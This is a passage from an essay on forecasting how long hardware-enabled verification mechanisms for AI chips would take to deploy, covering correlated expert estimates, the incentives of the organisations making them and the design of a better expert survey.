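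A standard formula from statistics shows how much such overlap matters. If *n* people make equally uncertain estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. With six people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. With sixty people it is still just under 2. The true correlation is unknown, and these six sources don't even estimate the same quantity, so the formula is only illustrative. But it explains why asking more people who have read the same few reports would add very little.

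Many of the authors also want governments to act. MIRI, where Barnett works, wants an off switch for AI development, and CNAS proposed the mechanisms whose timing it estimated. That doesn't make them wrong, but it does affect which estimates get published. Authors have little reason to write a plan for using the window if they think it has closed, or to hurry if they think it will stay open for fifty years. Published estimates will therefore tend to cluster around a short but sufficient time, even if informed people as a whole disagree much more.

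Industry has the opposite incentive. Nvidia's engineers probably know more about the lead time than anyone else quoted here, but the company's public denials that it could track its chips were a poor guide to how long the work would take.

The blogger's American forecast has the earliest clear deadline, the start of 2028. Wiblin's five years end in June 2028, though he didn't say how anyone would tell that the era was over. CNAS, Ansari and Barnett gave nothing precise enough to score. Since none of these forecasts has been tested yet, their arguments deserve more weight than their dates.

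### What a proper survey would ask

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the lead time to large-scale use among the questions that still need investigation, along with cost and the effect on operations. A survey could help if it didn't simply ask when the window will close. Each respondent would need to know the goal, the mechanism, the opponent and the share of chips to be covered. For example:

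- If leading chipmakers began work in January 2027 with full government support, when would a tamper-evident location check survive a year of attacks by a team with $10 million?
- When will 500 H100s, running for a year, be enough to train a model as capable as the best of December 2026?
- When will Chinese factories first make a million H100-equivalents in a year without foreign memory or newly imported equipment?
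- If inspectors had access to every declared data centre from 2028, how many H100-equivalents could a major power still hide from them?

Respondents should give the dates by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and be allowed to answer "never", because a single median leaves out too much. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for treaty verification that ran from two years to never, which can't be averaged sensibly. Respondents should also estimate the chance that a regime is ready in time, because faster AI progress could shorten both the lead time and the window.

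Chip security engineers can estimate how long a device takes to build, and former arms inspectors know how long it takes to get one into a foreign facility, but neither group has special knowledge of when AI will automate research. The organisers should include Chinese engineers, industry sceptics and people who have never written about AI governance, and should publish each group's answers separately. They could also show CNAS's estimate to a randomly chosen half of the respondents before asking for a lead time. If that half's answers were much closer to CNAS's than the other half's, much of the apparent agreement in this field would be due to that one estimate.

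Some questions should have answers within a year or two, such as whether Commerce will propose its chip rule on time, or how many chips Nvidia's tracking software will cover by the end of 2027. Scoring experts' forecasts on these questions would give governments some reason to trust one expert's date over another's, though good short-term forecasters aren't always good at longer forecasts.
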